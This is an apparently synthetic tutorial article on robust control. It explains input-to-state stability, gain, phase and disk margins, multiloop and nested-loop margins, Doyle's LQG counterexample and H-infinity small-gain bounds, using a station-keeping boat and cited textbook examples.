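# Input-to-state stability and robust control margins: guarantees graded by the size of the disturbance

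## What a guarantee graded by disturbance size says

Control engineering is the design of devices that make a physical system behave as intended, such as thermostats, autopilots and the regulators that hold a power grid at its frequency. Every design relies on a mathematical model, and no model matches the real system exactly. Wind gusts, sensors give wrong readings, and motors age. Robust control deals with this mismatch by trying to prove in advance how much worse a system can behave when conditions differ from those assumed. For linear systems, in which doubling the input doubles the response, engineers often state the answer as a margin, the amount of change the system tolerates before it becomes unstable. For nonlinear systems, a standard tool is input-to-state stability, which bounds the system's motion in terms of the size of the disturbances acting on it.

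A guarantee graded by disturbance size weakens gradually as the disturbance grows. Most guarantees in engineering and software instead depend on an assumption that either holds or fails.

### A boat beside a buoy

A boat has to hold its place beside a buoy while a current pushes it sideways. Let x be its distance from the buoy in metres, w the speed of the current in metres per second, and u the speed that the thruster adds. The rate of change of x is then dx/dt = u + w. An onboard computer measures x and sets u = −x, so a boat half a metre off station heads back at half a metre per second. Putting the two together gives

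dx/dt = −x + w.

This is a feedback loop because the measured result of the motion returns as an input to it. The plant is the thing being controlled, here the boat with its thruster, and the controller is the rule that picks u from the measurement. The state is the set of numbers that, together with all later inputs, determines the later motion; for the boat it is x alone. A loop is stable if, with no outside disturbance, it returns to rest after a displacement and small displacements stay small on the way. In still water the boat closes about 63% of the remaining distance every second.

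"Nominal" describes the assumed case, with a perfect model and nothing pushing on the boat. A disturbance is any departure from that: an outside signal such as the current, a measurement error, or an error in the model of the boat. Feedback reduces the effect of the current, but Åström (2020) notes in *Feedback Fundamentals* that it may also cause instability and that it carries measurement noise into the system.

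### The conditional guarantee and its silence

An ordinary theorem about the boat is that if it starts within 0.1 m of the buoy and the current never exceeds 0.1 m/s in either direction, it stays within 0.1 m of the buoy. At x = 0.1, the rate of change of x is −0.1 + w, which cannot be positive because w is at most 0.1, so the boat cannot drift farther out. The same argument applies at x = −0.1 with the signs reversed.

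Now suppose the current is 0.15. The theorem has the form "if A, then G", and A is false, so the theorem is true whatever the boat does and we can't use it to infer where the boat goes. A guarantee like this is brittle, meaning it gives no information once its assumption fails, whether the current is 0.1001 or much stronger.

The boat itself only drifts out to 0.15 m and stays there. The theorem does not imply this, because it also holds, with the same proof, for a boat that behaves much worse. Suppose a second boat behaves identically within 0.1 m of the buoy, but beyond that distance an extra flow carries it outward at a speed of ten times the excess distance per second. Starting at the buoy in a current of 0.15, it passes 0.1 m after about 1.1 seconds, and one second later the equation puts it more than 40 metres away. Brittleness is a property of the theorem, so a system with only a brittle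 guarantee may be sturdy or fail badly.

An automated design tool can make this worse by exploiting the gap. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) discusses programs that generate a controller from a logical specification of the form "assumption implies guarantee". Its example is a flight control system that must work on the assumption that fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. When the 101st arrives, the specification no longer requires anything of the system, so a controller that stops serving planes altogether satisfies it as well as one that responds a little late. A tool that also minimises circuit size may pick the controller that stops, because its circuit can be smaller. Bloem and colleagues want a small violation of the assumption to cause only a small loss.

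*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) surveys 104 papers on cyber-physical systems, meaning physical machinery under computer control. It describes an assumption as the bridge from a property of the model to a property of the deployed system; if the assumption fails, the guarantee should not be trusted. Of the labels it assigns to the papers' guarantees, 27% are for safety, 11% for robustness, 4% for resilience and 3% for stability. The 11% is not a count of graded guarantees, because the robustness label covers anything that persists under bounded uncertainty. That would include brittle guarantees such as the boat theorem, with its limit of 0.1.

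### Replacing the cliff with a slope

A graded guarantee has the form

loss ≤ γ(size of the disturbance),

where γ is an increasing function that is zero at zero. For the boat, solving the equation gives x(t) as a fading remnant of the starting point plus a weighted total of past currents, in which recent currents count most and the weights add up to less than one. The total therefore cannot exceed the largest current so far:

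|x(t)| ≤ e^(−t) |x(0)| + max |w|.

At w = 0.15 the boat settles within 0.15 m. Every stable linear system has a bound of this type, and Sontag, in *Input to State Stability and Related Notions*, gives an explicit formula for the constant that multiplies the largest disturbance. For the boat it equals 1. That constant is the gain, and because the bound is a constant times the disturbance's size, the guarantee is proportional as well as graded. (The formal definition of input-to-state stability allows more general functions in place of the constant.)

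A graded guarantee implies a conditional guarantee for each limit on the disturbance. If there is a rock 0.12 m from the buoy, the bound shows that a boat starting at the buoy avoids it in any current below 0.12 m/s. At 0.15 m/s the bound no longer rules out a collision, but it still limits how far past the rock's position the boat could go, which may be what a designer needs to choose a fender. The actual motion can be much smaller than the bound. If the current is 0.15 sin(10t) m/s, the boat eventually moves only about 0.015 m either way, a tenth of what the guarantee allows.

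Grading needs a number for the disturbance and a number for the loss, which are obvious for a current and a distance but not for a failed communication channel. In *A Notion of Robustness for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Rungger and Tabuada (2013) treat disturbances as run-time violations of design-time assumptions, and require the designer to supply two cost functions, one to measure the disturbance and one to measure the behaviour. Their definition also requires the effect of an isolated disturbance to die away, as the boat's displacement does once the current stops. *Robustness-by-Construction Synthesis* (2022) extends the proportional version to logical specifications, and *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) proposes it for language-model agents.

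### What a graded claim has to name

A claim that a system is "robust to disturbances" is meaningful only if it specifies where the disturbance enters, how to measure it, what counts as loss, and over what range the bound holds.

Even for the boat, the effect of a disturbance depends on where it enters the system. If the controller is made ten times as aggressive, u = −10x, a current of 0.15 m/s displaces the boat by only 0.015 m, a tenth as far as before. But a position sensor error of 0.15 m still displaces it by the full 0.15 m, because the controller drives the measured distance to zero rather than the true distance.

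The size of a signal is usually measured by its peak, the largest value it ever reaches, or its energy, the integral of its square over all time. (Engineers usually quote the square root of the energy, so that doubling the signal doubles the number.) A steady current of 0.15 has a peak of 0.15 and infinite energy, while a brief surge may have a high peak and little energy. Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum (1990), in *Feedback Control Theory*, tabulate the gain of a linear system for each pairing of input and output measures. Their formulas show that the original boat's gain depends on the measures chosen. It is 1 from peak to peak, 1 from energy to energy, and about 0.71 from energy to peak. From peak to energy it is infinite, because a steady current holds the boat off station forever and the squared displacement adds up without limit. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems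 and Control*, give the example of a device whose output repeats its first input forever, which has a finite peak gain but an infinite energy gain.

Readers most easily overlook the range over which a guarantee holds. Another of Dahleh and colleagues' examples, dx/dt = −x + e^(xw), settles at x = 1 when w is zero. A constant w of 0.2 moves it from there only to about 1.3, but if the system starts above 12.7, the same w makes x grow without bound. At w = 1, x grows without bound from every starting point. A graded bound for this system must therefore come with limits on both the disturbance and the starting point. Li and colleagues found that many published safety and robustness claims hold only from a declared set of starting states, which makes two "robust" methods hard to compare when their sets do not overlap.

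### The loop seen by frequency

Peak and energy each reduce a signal to one number, but engineers can keep more detail for linear systems. When the input to a stable linear system is a sine wave, the output settles into a sine wave of the same frequency, larger or smaller and shifted in time. The frequency response records both effects as one complex number per frequency. Its length is the amplification, and its angle, called the phase, gives the shift.

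Write P for the response of the plant and C for that of the controller. Their product L = PC is the loop transfer function, the effect of one trip around the loop with the loop cut open. Suppose that the boat must follow a moving target r. Its output is y = Le, where e = r − y is the tracking error, so e = r/(1 + L). The two closed-loop responses from which engineers compute most margins follow directly:

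- the sensitivity S = 1/(1 + L) takes the target to the tracking error, and is also the factor by which feedback changes the displacement that a current would otherwise cause;
- the complementary sensitivity T = L/(1 + L) takes the target to the output, and, with its sign reversed, takes sensor error to the output.

S and T sum to 1 at every frequency, so they cannot both be small at the same frequency. For the original boat, L = 1/(jω), where ω is the frequency in radians per second and j is the square root of −1. At ω = 0.1, roughly one cycle a minute, S has length 0.10 and T has length 0.995. The loop therefore removes nine tenths of the displacement that a slow current would cause, but follows a slow sensor error almost completely. At ω = 10 the two lengths are swapped. Doyle and colleagues call the tradeoff between a small S and a small T the main issue in design.

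### When the model itself is wrong

The current adds to the boat's motion without changing how the boat responds to its controller, while an error in the model does change that response. Doyle and colleagues separate these two effects in the equation y = (P + Δ)u + n, where n is an unknown outside signal and Δ is the unknown part of the plant. Their opening example is the Keck telescope in Hawaii, whose main mirror has 36 separately steered segments. Wind on the mirror is an outside signal, and imprecision in the equations for how the segments and actuators move is a model error.

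Suppose the boat's thruster falls short of the commanded thrust by a fraction δ. The equation becomes dx/dt = −(1 − δ)x + w, and the boat settles within |w|/(1 − δ) of the buoy. Losing a tenth of the thrust increases this bound by 11%, losing half doubles it, and losing nine tenths multiplies it by ten. At δ = 1 the thruster is dead and a steady current carries the boat away. Beyond 1, as with a thruster wired backwards, the slightest nudge sends the boat away from the buoy without limit even in still water, which no current of any fixed strength could do under the nominal loop.

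If the missing thrust is treated as one more outside signal, its size, δ|x|, depends on x, which the bound is supposed to limit. The earlier bound becomes |x| ≤ |w| + δ|x|, which limits |x| only if δ is below 1. It then rearranges to the same |w|/(1 − δ). For linear loops, Doyle and colleagues derive a worst-case tracking error of |W₁S|/(1 − |W₂T|) at each frequency, where W₁ weights the error by its importance and W₂ is the largest relative model error at that frequency. The term |W₂T| corresponds to δ, and the error grows without limit as |W₂T| approaches 1.

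### Shapes of the bound

When the system is nonlinear, outside signals can also produce a bound with a finite margin. The table compares three thrusters, with w now the current alone and the model exact. The second is weak near the buoy. The third levels off at about 1.57 m/s, as real thrusters do at some speed. Sontag uses its equation as an example of a system that is stable when undisturbed but whose state can grow without bound under a bounded input.

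| Motion | Boat settles within, for currents up to c | c = 0.1 | c = 0.15 | c = 1.5 | Range of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dx/dt = −x + w | c (proportional) | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.5 | any |
| dx/dt = −x³ + w | cube root of c (increasing, not proportional) | 0.46 | 0.53 | 1.1 | any |
| dx/dt = −arctan x + w | tan c (rises to infinity at a finite margin) | 0.10 | 0.15 | 14 | below 1.57 |

All three boats return to the buoy in still water. The cubic one copes best with the strong current and worst with the weak ones. A current of 0.001 m/s displaces it by 0.1 m. The boat whose thrust levels off behaves almost the same as the proportional one at 0.15 m/s, so someone testing it in gentle water would have little warning of what happens near 1.57 m/s.

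A bound on the state can also stay moderate right up to the disturbance size at which it stops holding. In the system dx/dt = −x + e^(xw), started at its nominal resting point of 1, a constant disturbance of 0.36 moves the state by less than 2. At 0.37 the system has no resting point, and the state goes to infinity.

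## Measuring gain and phase margins, one loop at a time and together

The boat in the previous section can still return to the buoy in still water as long as it keeps some fraction of its thrust, however small. But a thruster can also respond late, and a push that arrives late enough adds to the motion it should oppose. Gain margins measure how much error in strength a loop tolerates before it becomes unstable, and phase and delay margins measure how much error in timing. Real errors usually combine the two, and a loop that tolerates a lot of either alone may tolerate very little of both at once.

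### How close the curve comes to −1

As the frequency ω rises from zero, the loop transfer function L traces a path in the complex plane called the Nyquist curve. The critical point is −1. If L = −1 at some frequency, a sine wave of that frequency travels around the loop and returns at its original size with its sign reversed. The controller subtracts the measurement, which reverses the sign again, so the wave sustains itself with no input. At that frequency, 1 + L is zero and the sensitivity S = 1/(1 + L) is infinite. The curve of a stable loop winds around −1 the correct number of times (none, if L is itself stable), and if L changes gradually, the loop stays stable until the curve touches −1.

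Suppose that the true loop is fL, where f is a complex number that equals 1 in the nominal case. A positive real f changes only the gain, and an f of length 1 changes only the phase. Seiler, Packard and Gahinet (2020), in *An Introduction to Disk Margins*, define the gain margin as the range of positive real f around 1 that keeps the loop stable, and the phase margin as the largest angle, in either direction, up to which it stays stable. One of their examples is

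L(s) = 25/(s³ + 10s² + 10s + 10), with s = jω.

The loop's Nyquist curve crosses the negative real axis at −0.28, so the gain can grow by a factor of 3.6 before that crossing reaches −1. Reducing the gain does not destabilize the loop. The curve crosses the unit circle at 1.78 rad/s, 29.1° away from −1, and this angle is the phase margin.

A delay of τ seconds rotates the point at frequency ω by ωτ radians, so the delay margin is the phase margin in radians divided by the frequency of the crossing. If the curve crosses the circle several times, the smallest such ratio counts. Here the delay margin is 0.508/1.78, or 0.29 seconds. The boat's curve runs along the negative imaginary axis and crosses the circle at 1 rad/s with a phase margin of 90°, which gives an unlimited gain margin and a delay margin of 1.57 seconds. The controller that is ten times as aggressive also has a phase margin of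 90°, but its curve crosses the circle at 10 rad/s, so its delay margin is only 0.157 seconds.

### Passing both tests and failing

Gain and phase margins measure the distance from the Nyquist curve to −1 along two directions, but the curve can also approach −1 from a direction between them. Technion's *Introduction to Control* gives the usual targets as 6 to 12 decibels of gain (6 decibels is a factor of about 2) and 45° to 60° of phase. It then sketches a curve that has infinite gain and phase margins but passes very close to −1.

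Seiler and colleagues construct an extreme example with seven states. Its gain can fall to 0.2 or rise to 2.1 times the nominal value, and its phase margin is 45°, so it would pass most checks. Evaluating their formula near 2.34 rad/s puts the Nyquist curve about 0.12 from −1. Raising the gain by 8% while adding 6° of phase lag brings the loop to the edge of instability. They remark that this problem rarely arose when engineers designed simple controllers by hand with graphs, because those controllers had too few adjustable parameters to produce such a loop. An optimiser searching over a rich class of controllers can improve both classical margins while making the loop more fragile to simultaneous changes in gain and phase.

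The shortest distance from the curve to −1 is a better single number. It equals the smallest value of |1 + L| and the reciprocal of the peak of |S|, so the loop with seven states amplifies some disturbances about eightfold even when its model is exact. The University of Illinois' *Margins from Nyquist Plots* recommends a distance of at least 0.4, which limits the peak of |S| to 2.5 and guarantees stability for gain factors from 0.71 to 1.67, or for phase changes up to 23°.

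### The symmetric disk margin

The shortest distance treats increases and decreases in gain unequally. The symmetric disk margin removes this asymmetry by writing the unknown factor as

f = (1 + d/2)/(1 − d/2),

where d is a complex number and d = 0 is the nominal case. Real values of d change the gain, imaginary values change the phase, and other values change both. Reversing the sign of d turns f into 1/f, so doubling the gain counts as the same size of error as halving it. The values of f with |d| below some limit α (less than 2) fill a disk around 1.

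The loop reaches the edge of instability when 1 + fL = 0 at some frequency. Substituting for f and multiplying through by 1 − d/2 gives

(1 + L) − (d/2)(1 − L) = 0.

Since S − T = (1 − L)/(1 + L), dividing by 1 + L leaves

(d/2)(S − T) = 1.

The smallest d that solves this at a given frequency has size 2/|S − T|. The disk margin is the smallest such size over all frequencies:

α = 2/(peak of |S − T|).

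If |d| is less than α, the left side of the equation has size less than 1 at every frequency, so the equation has no solution and the curve cannot touch −1. This is a case of the small-gain theorem, which a later section uses for more general errors. Setting d = ±α gives a guaranteed gain range from (2 − α)/(2 + α) to its reciprocal, and d = jα gives a guaranteed phase of 2 arctan(α/2).

For the loop with the 25 in its numerator, the peak of |S − T| is 4.37, at 1.94 rad/s, so α = 0.46. The guaranteed gain range is 0.63 to 1.59 and the guaranteed phase is 26°. Both are smaller than the classical margins of 3.6 and 29.1° because the guarantee covers every combination in the disk. The guarantee is tight because a value of f on the edge of the disk, equivalent to a 23% increase in gain with a lag of 23°, destabilises the loop. Seiler and colleagues calculate this value and show how to build a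 linear system with the same effect, which an engineer can insert into a detailed nonlinear simulation. MathWorks' *Stability Analysis Using Disk Margins* shows how the gain and phase allowances trade off for the same loop. If the phase may vary by about 17° either way, the safe gain range narrows from about ±4 to about ±3 decibels.

Disturbance amplification grows before the margin runs out. If f moves a fraction t of the way along the straight line from 1 to the destabilising value, then 1 + fL at the critical frequency equals (1 − t)(1 + L), so the loop amplifies disturbances there by 1/(1 − t) times the nominal amount. In this loop, the nominal amplification at 1.94 rad/s is 2.4, and it rises to 4.9 halfway to the destabilising value. The boat's bound grew in the same way when its thruster weakened.

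Guaranteeing stability when the gain doubles or halves requires (2 + α)/(2 − α) = 2, so α must be 2/3, which also guarantees a phase margin of 37°. NASA's *Multi-loop Disk Margins* (2025) gives the same rule of thumb of ±6 decibels and ±37° but mistakenly prints the required α as 1/3, which guarantees only gain factors from 0.71 to 1.4 and about 19° of phase.

Whether a given α is enough depends on how wrong the model may be at the critical frequency. Seiler and colleagues plot the measured frequency responses of many hard disk drives against the simple model a designer would use. The model is accurate up to 2 or 3 rad/s on their normalised frequency scale, and beyond that the drives differ from it in both gain and phase. A phase margin of 45° might be enough for a loop that acts only below that frequency, but not for a faster one. Seiler and colleagues therefore suggest plotting 2/|S − T|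 against frequency, which can also reveal a weak point far from the usual crossing, such as a poorly damped vibration.

### A spinning satellite with two inputs

Many plants have several inputs, and the simplest way to test them is to vary one while holding the others at their nominal values. Seiler and colleagues and NASA both use a simplified spinning satellite to show how badly this can mislead. The satellite has two inputs and two measured outputs, and a constant a = 10 sets how strongly its two motions affect each other. The controller feeds each output back to the matching input. If the true input gains are f₁ and f₂ instead of 1, the equations of motion become

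dx₁/dt = −f₁x₁ + a(1 − f₁)x₂

dx₂/dt = −a(1 − f₂)x₁ − f₂x₂.

With both gains exactly 1, the coupling terms cancel and each equation is that of the boat in still water. For positive gains the loop is stable exactly when

f₁f₂ + a²(1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) > 0.

If f₂ = 1, the second term is zero and the condition holds for every positive f₁. Likewise, if f₁ = 1, it holds for every positive f₂. Each loop alone therefore has an unlimited gain margin. Like the boat, it also has a phase margin of 90° and a disk margin of 2, the highest possible value. But if f₁ = 0.9 and f₂ = 1.1, the first term is 0.99 and the second is −1, so the sum is negative and the satellite is unstable.

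These errors destabilize the loop only if they have opposite signs. If both gains are 0.9, the sum is 1.81 and the loop is comfortably stable. For gains of 1 − ε and 1 + ε, the stability boundary is at ε = 1/√(1 + a²), which is 0.0995 here and smaller for a satellite with stronger coupling. At gains of 0.9 and 1.1, the motion grows slowly, taking about 200 seconds to increase by a factor of 2.7. At 0.8 and 1.2, the same growth takes about one second.

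The joint disk margin is the largest common limit on the size of d when each channel can have a different d. For the satellite's two inputs it is 0.0997, which corresponds to gains between 0.905 and 1.105 or phase changes up to 5.7°. This figure is a guaranteed lower bound, because joint margins are generally hard to compute exactly. The software bounds them using the structured singular value and puts this one between 0.0997 and 0.0999. When the two outputs may also have errors, the margin falls to about half, 0.0498, which allows about 5% of gain error in each channel.

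American military specifications once required tests that varied one feedback path of an aircraft at a time. Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans (1980) quote these specifications in *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs* and object that a change in speed or altitude alters the effectiveness of all the control surfaces at once.

### A fast loop around a slower one

Engineers often place one feedback loop inside another. In an aircraft, an inner loop may control how fast the nose pitches while an outer loop controls vertical acceleration by setting the inner loop's target. The usual advice is to make the inner loop much faster than the outer one. NASA tests this advice with an inner loop whose bandwidth, roughly the highest frequency at which it acts strongly, is 30 rad/s. With the outer loop disconnected, the inner loop has a disk margin of 1.23. The table gives the disk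 margins after the outer loop is connected, with the guaranteed phase margins in brackets.

| Outer-loop bandwidth | Error in the inner plant only | Error in the outer plant only | Errors in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 rad/s | 1.23 (63°) | 1.25 (64°) | 0.84 (46°) |
| 15 rad/s | 0.80 (43°) | 0.61 (34°) | 0.37 (21°) |

The guaranteed joint gain range is 0.41 to 2.45 with the slower outer loop and 0.69 to 1.45 with the faster one. The inner controller is the same in both cases, and testing the inner loop by itself would give 1.23 for each.

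Joint margins tend to shrink as a system gains inputs and outputs. NASA notes that large systems often cannot reach the usual target, and that engineers must then set the required margin from what they know about the particular machine. Seiler and colleagues analyse a flight-control model whose disk margin is 0.77 for errors at the plant input alone and 0.43 when the aerodynamic force and pitching moment may also be wrong.

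### Margins that come free with an optimal controller

The linear-quadratic regulator is the controller that minimises the total over time of two penalties, one on the squared state and one on the squared control effort. It assumes a linear model and a measurement of every state. The boat's rule u = −x is the linear-quadratic regulator when x² and u² carry equal weight.

The regulator has large margins even though this cost has no term for robustness. As Lehtomaki and colleagues explain, Kalman showed that with a single input the optimal loop satisfies |1 + L| ≥ 1 at every frequency. Its Nyquist curve therefore never enters the disk of radius 1 around −1, which covers the real axis from −2 to 0. Multiplying the gain by g is equivalent to moving the critical point from −1 to −1/g, which stays inside the disk for every g above 1/2. Changing the phase moves the critical point around the circle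 of radius 1 centred on zero, and the point reaches the edge of the disk after 60°. The regulator thus tolerates multiplying the gain by any factor above 1/2, or changing the phase by up to 60°.

Safonov and Athans (1977), in *Gain and phase margin for multiloop LQG regulators*, extended these margins to systems with several loops. Their result covers changes in all the gains at once or all the phases at once, but not arbitrary simultaneous changes in both. Tsitsiklis and Athans (1983), in *Guaranteed Robustness Properties of Multivariable, Nonlinear, Stochastic Optimal Regulators*, extended the same margins to nonlinear plants whose motion depends linearly on the control, provided that the control penalty is quadratic and the controller measures every state exactly.

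Lehtomaki and colleagues point out that, with several inputs, the guarantee needs a cost that penalises each input separately; a cost that also penalises products of inputs can make the gain margin arbitrarily small. The lower limit of 1/2 matters when an actuator saturates, since its effective gain falls as the demand on it grows. They cite a study of automatic depth control for the Trident submarine in which saturation of one of the two actuators made the loop unstable. They also note that the condition |1 + L| ≥ 1 is an idealisation, because it requires L to fall no faster than 1/ω at high frequency. In physical systems L falls at least as fast as 1/ω², which takes the curve inside the disk.

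### Doyle's counterexample

Measuring every state is often expensive or impossible. The standard remedy is to estimate the states with a Kalman filter, which runs a copy of the model alongside the plant and corrects it with the available measurements. Feeding these estimates to the regulator gives the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller, which is optimal when the disturbances are Gaussian noise of known strength. In 1978 John Doyle showed that this controller has no guaranteed margins by giving an example of a plant on which they can be arbitrarily small.

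The plant has two states and one measurement:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + mu + w

y = x₁ + v.

Here w is process noise of intensity σ, v is sensor noise of intensity 1, and m is the true input gain. The filter is designed for m = 1. The cost penalises q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The optimal control is −f times the sum of the two estimated states, where f = 2 + √(4 + q) is now a regulator gain rather than an error factor. The filter corrects both estimates by d times the measurement error, where d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

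Eliminating the estimates leaves one polynomial equation, whose four roots must all have negative real parts for the loop to be stable:

(s − 1)²[(s − 1 + d)(s − 1 + f) + d + f] + m·d·f·(2s − 1) = 0.

All the coefficients of such a polynomial must be positive. The constant term is 1 + (1 − m)df and the coefficient of s is d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df, which gives two necessary conditions:

m < 1 + 1/(df) and m > 1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df).

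As q and σ grow, so do d and f, and the two limits approach 1 from above and below. When q and σ are both one million, the gain can rise by no more than one part in a million and fall by no more than one part in a thousand. Engineers had often raised q and σ to try to make a design less sensitive. Lowering them hardly helps, because the upper limit approaches only 1.0625 as both approach zero.

With q = σ = 1, the two conditions hold for m between 0.88 and 1.06. They are necessary but not sufficient, and a full stability test narrows the range to 0.92 < m < 1.06. If the controller could measure both states, the same regulator gain would keep the plant stable for every m above 0.47.

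The robustness is lost because of the filter's internal model, which predicts the effect of each control action using m = 1. When the true gain differs, the filter's wrong predictions feed back into the control. Lehtomaki and colleagues show that the regulator would keep its margins if the filter's model changed along with the plant, but no designer can arrange that for an unknown error.

Optimality therefore does not imply robustness. The LQG controller minimises the average cost on the nominal plant, and that average does not include what happens at m = 1.06. The regulator's wide margins depend on a particular form of cost and on full measurement, so optimal controllers in general need not have them.

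### Loop transfer recovery

A designer can give up some optimality to get the margins back. *Robustness with observers* (Doyle and Stein, 1979) describes how to adjust the estimator so that the loop's response approaches that of the regulator with every state measured. In this method, known as loop transfer recovery, the designer adds fictitious noise to the filter's design model at the point where the control enters the plant. The filter then relies less on its prediction of the control's effect and more on the measurement.

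In Doyle's example the noise w enters both states equally, and raising σ makes the margins worse. If the designer instead assumes that the noise enters only the second state, where the control acts, σ = 1 still gives a narrow range for m, from 0.91 to 1.08. Raising σ to one million widens the range to between 0.52 and 6.05, with 51° of phase margin. But it also raises the larger of the filter's two correction gains from 4.6 to about 1,050, so the filter passes on much more measurement noise.

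According to *LTR General Concepts* (2021), exact recovery also requires a plant that has as many measurements as control inputs and is minimum phase, meaning that its inverse is stable. An aircraft whose tail briefly pushes it down before it climbs is not minimum phase when altitude is the measured output.

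## Bounding the effect of model error with the H-infinity norm

The disk margin allows the same gain and phase errors at every frequency, but most models describe slow motions well and fast ones badly. With the H-infinity norm, an engineer can allow a different amount of error at each frequency and calculate how much error the loop tolerates and how much performance it loses as the error grows toward that limit.

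### The largest amplification

For a stable linear system G with one input and one output, the H-infinity norm is the peak of the frequency response:

‖G‖∞ = the largest value of |G(jω)| over all frequencies ω.

The peak of |S| in the previous section was therefore the H-infinity norm of S. A system with several inputs responds more strongly to some combinations of them than to others, and its norm is the amplification of the worst combination at the worst frequency. (In matrix terms, this is the largest singular value of the response.)

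The norm is also the worst ratio of output size to input size when size is measured as the square root of a signal's energy. By Parseval's theorem, a signal's energy is, up to a constant factor, the sum of its energy at each frequency. The system multiplies the energy at frequency ω by |G(jω)|², which is never more than ‖G‖∞², so it multiplies the total energy by at most ‖G‖∞². No smaller bound holds because, as Doyle and colleagues show, an input concentrated in a narrow enough band around the peak frequency brings the ratio of sizes arbitrarily close to ‖G‖∞.

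For a fixed linear loop, the H-infinity norm bounds the effect of an outside signal in proportion to the signal's size, however large it is. For the boat, the norm is 1, the energy-to-energy gain given in the first section. A model error, unlike an outside signal, changes G.

### Putting a size on model error

Engineers commonly write the true plant in one of two ways:

- P + WΔ, where the error adds to the model's response;
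- (1 + WΔ)P, where the error multiplies it.

Here Δ is an unknown stable system with a norm of at most 1, and W is a known weight that sets how large the error may be at each frequency. In the multiplicative form, |W| is the largest relative error. If |W| = 0.1 at some frequency, the true response there lies in a disk centered on the nominal response, with a radius of 10% of the nominal magnitude. Δ can have any phase, so the error can point in any direction.

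To choose W, an engineer can measure the plant's frequency response several times, compute each measurement's relative difference from the model, and pick a curve that lies above all the results. Doyle and colleagues also give an example in which the model omits a delay τ of up to 0.1 seconds. The relative error is then |e^(−jωτ) − 1|, which is small for slow signals and reaches 2 for fast ones. The magnitude of W = 0.21s/(0.1s + 1) lies above this error at every frequency.

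This weight overestimates the error caused by the delay. At 10 rad/s it allows a relative error of 1.48, while a delay of 0.1 seconds produces only 0.96, and the disk also contains pure gain errors that no delay could cause. A controller designed for the whole disk may therefore perform worse than one designed for the delay alone. Doyle and colleagues accept this possible loss of performance because disks make the analysis simple, and they recommend including some error of this kind in every model to cover unmodelled fast dynamics.

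### The linear small-gain theorem

Any loop with one unknown part can be redrawn as two systems feeding each other: the unknown Δ, and a system M that contains everything else. Suppose that both are stable. The small-gain theorem gives the stability margin as

m = 1/‖M‖∞.

The loop is stable for every Δ with a norm below m. For any limit above m, some stable Δ within that limit makes the loop unstable.

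The first half follows from the Nyquist criterion. One trip around the loop multiplies a sine wave of frequency ω by M(jω)Δ(jω), which has magnitude below 1 at every frequency if ‖Δ‖∞ < m. The Nyquist curve then stays inside the unit circle, so it cannot reach or encircle the critical point. Since M and Δ are both stable, the loop is therefore stable.

The second half requires building a bad Δ, and NASA's *Robust Control Design and Analysis* (2025) gives a recipe:

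1. Find a frequency ω₀ at which |M| is larger than 1 divided by the chosen limit.
2. Let δ = 1/M(jω₀). This complex number is smaller than the limit, and a Δ equal to δ at ω₀ would return a sine wave of that frequency unchanged after each trip, so that it never dies away.
3. Build a real system with that response. An amplifier with gain |δ| followed by a delay will do, because a delay can produce any phase lag at ω₀ and does not change the amplification at any frequency.

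Versions of the theorem for nonlinear systems use increasing functions in place of the norms.

For a multiplicative error, the quantity that must not reach zero is 1 + (1 + WΔ)L, which factors into

(1 + L)(1 + WΔT).

The nominal loop is stable, so only the second factor matters. Here M = −WT, so the margin is 1/‖WT‖∞, and the loop is stable for all the modelled errors if ‖WT‖∞ < 1. For an additive error, WCS replaces WT. For the symmetric disk margin, M = (S − T)/2.

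With several inputs, Δ is a matrix that may mix the channels in any way. For the spinning satellite with W = 1, NASA finds ‖T‖∞ = 10.05, which gives a margin of 0.0995. This is the same limit as in the previous section for gain errors of opposite sign in the two channels, so allowing arbitrary mixing does not lower the margin here. In other systems it can lower the margin a lot, which is why the structured singular value was developed.

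### A good phase margin that is not enough

NASA's worked example has the plant and weight

P = 5/(s + 2), W = (s + 2)/(0.01s + 20).

The weight allows 10% relative error for slow signals, about 100% at 20 rad/s, and more at higher frequencies. NASA compares two proportional-integral controllers.

With the slower controller, the loop has a bandwidth of 6 rad/s and a phase margin of 91°. ‖WT‖∞ is 0.3, which gives a margin of 3.3 against model error, so the loop would stay stable even if the errors were three times as large as W allows.

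The faster loop has a bandwidth of 30 rad/s and a phase margin of 76°, well above the usual targets. Its gain margin is unlimited because its Nyquist curve never crosses the negative real axis. But |WT| reaches 1.42 at 199 rad/s, so the robust stability margin is only 0.70 and the loop fails the test. NASA constructs a first-order Δ of size 0.70 that makes the loop oscillate indefinitely at 199 rad/s.

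The phase margin does not detect this because it measures the loop near 30 rad/s. At 199 rad/s, the nominal loop transfer function has a magnitude of only 0.14, but based on NASA's numbers, the destabilising plant responds about seven times as strongly as the model and lags it by a further 88°. An unmodelled vibration might cause this difference. The theorem takes W as given, so it does not establish whether this particular machine could behave that way. If measurements showed that the errors never exceed 60% of what W allows, the faster controller would pass.

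### How the loss grows before the margin runs out

The worst-case tracking error quoted in the first section comes from the effect of a multiplicative error on the sensitivity, which becomes

S/(1 + WΔT).

If Δ has size at most r, the denominator has length at least 1 − r|WT|, so as long as r|WT| is below 1,

|S perturbed| ≤ |S|/(1 − r|WT|).

An error reaches this bound when its phase makes WΔT a negative real number. The table gives the factor by which such an error multiplies the nominal sensitivity when |WT| = 0.3.

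| Size of model error, r | Factor | Increase over nominal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.18 | 18% |
| 1 | 1.43 | 43% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 150% |
| 3 | 10 | 900% |
| 3.3 | 100 | 9,900% |
| 3.33 and above | no bound | – |

The worst-case loss grows faster than in proportion to the error and becomes unbounded at a finite error size. An engineer who tested only up to r = 0.5 and extrapolated linearly would expect the sensitivity to double at r = 3, but it can increase tenfold.

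For NASA's slower controller, |WT| stays close to 0.3 from about 30 to 500 rad/s, where the nominal |S| is close to 1. *Robust Control* (Seiler, 2019) gives |S| ≤ 2 as a typical design limit. The loop can exceed that limit once r passes 1.67, half the value at which it can become unstable.

### Measuring the distance between two plants

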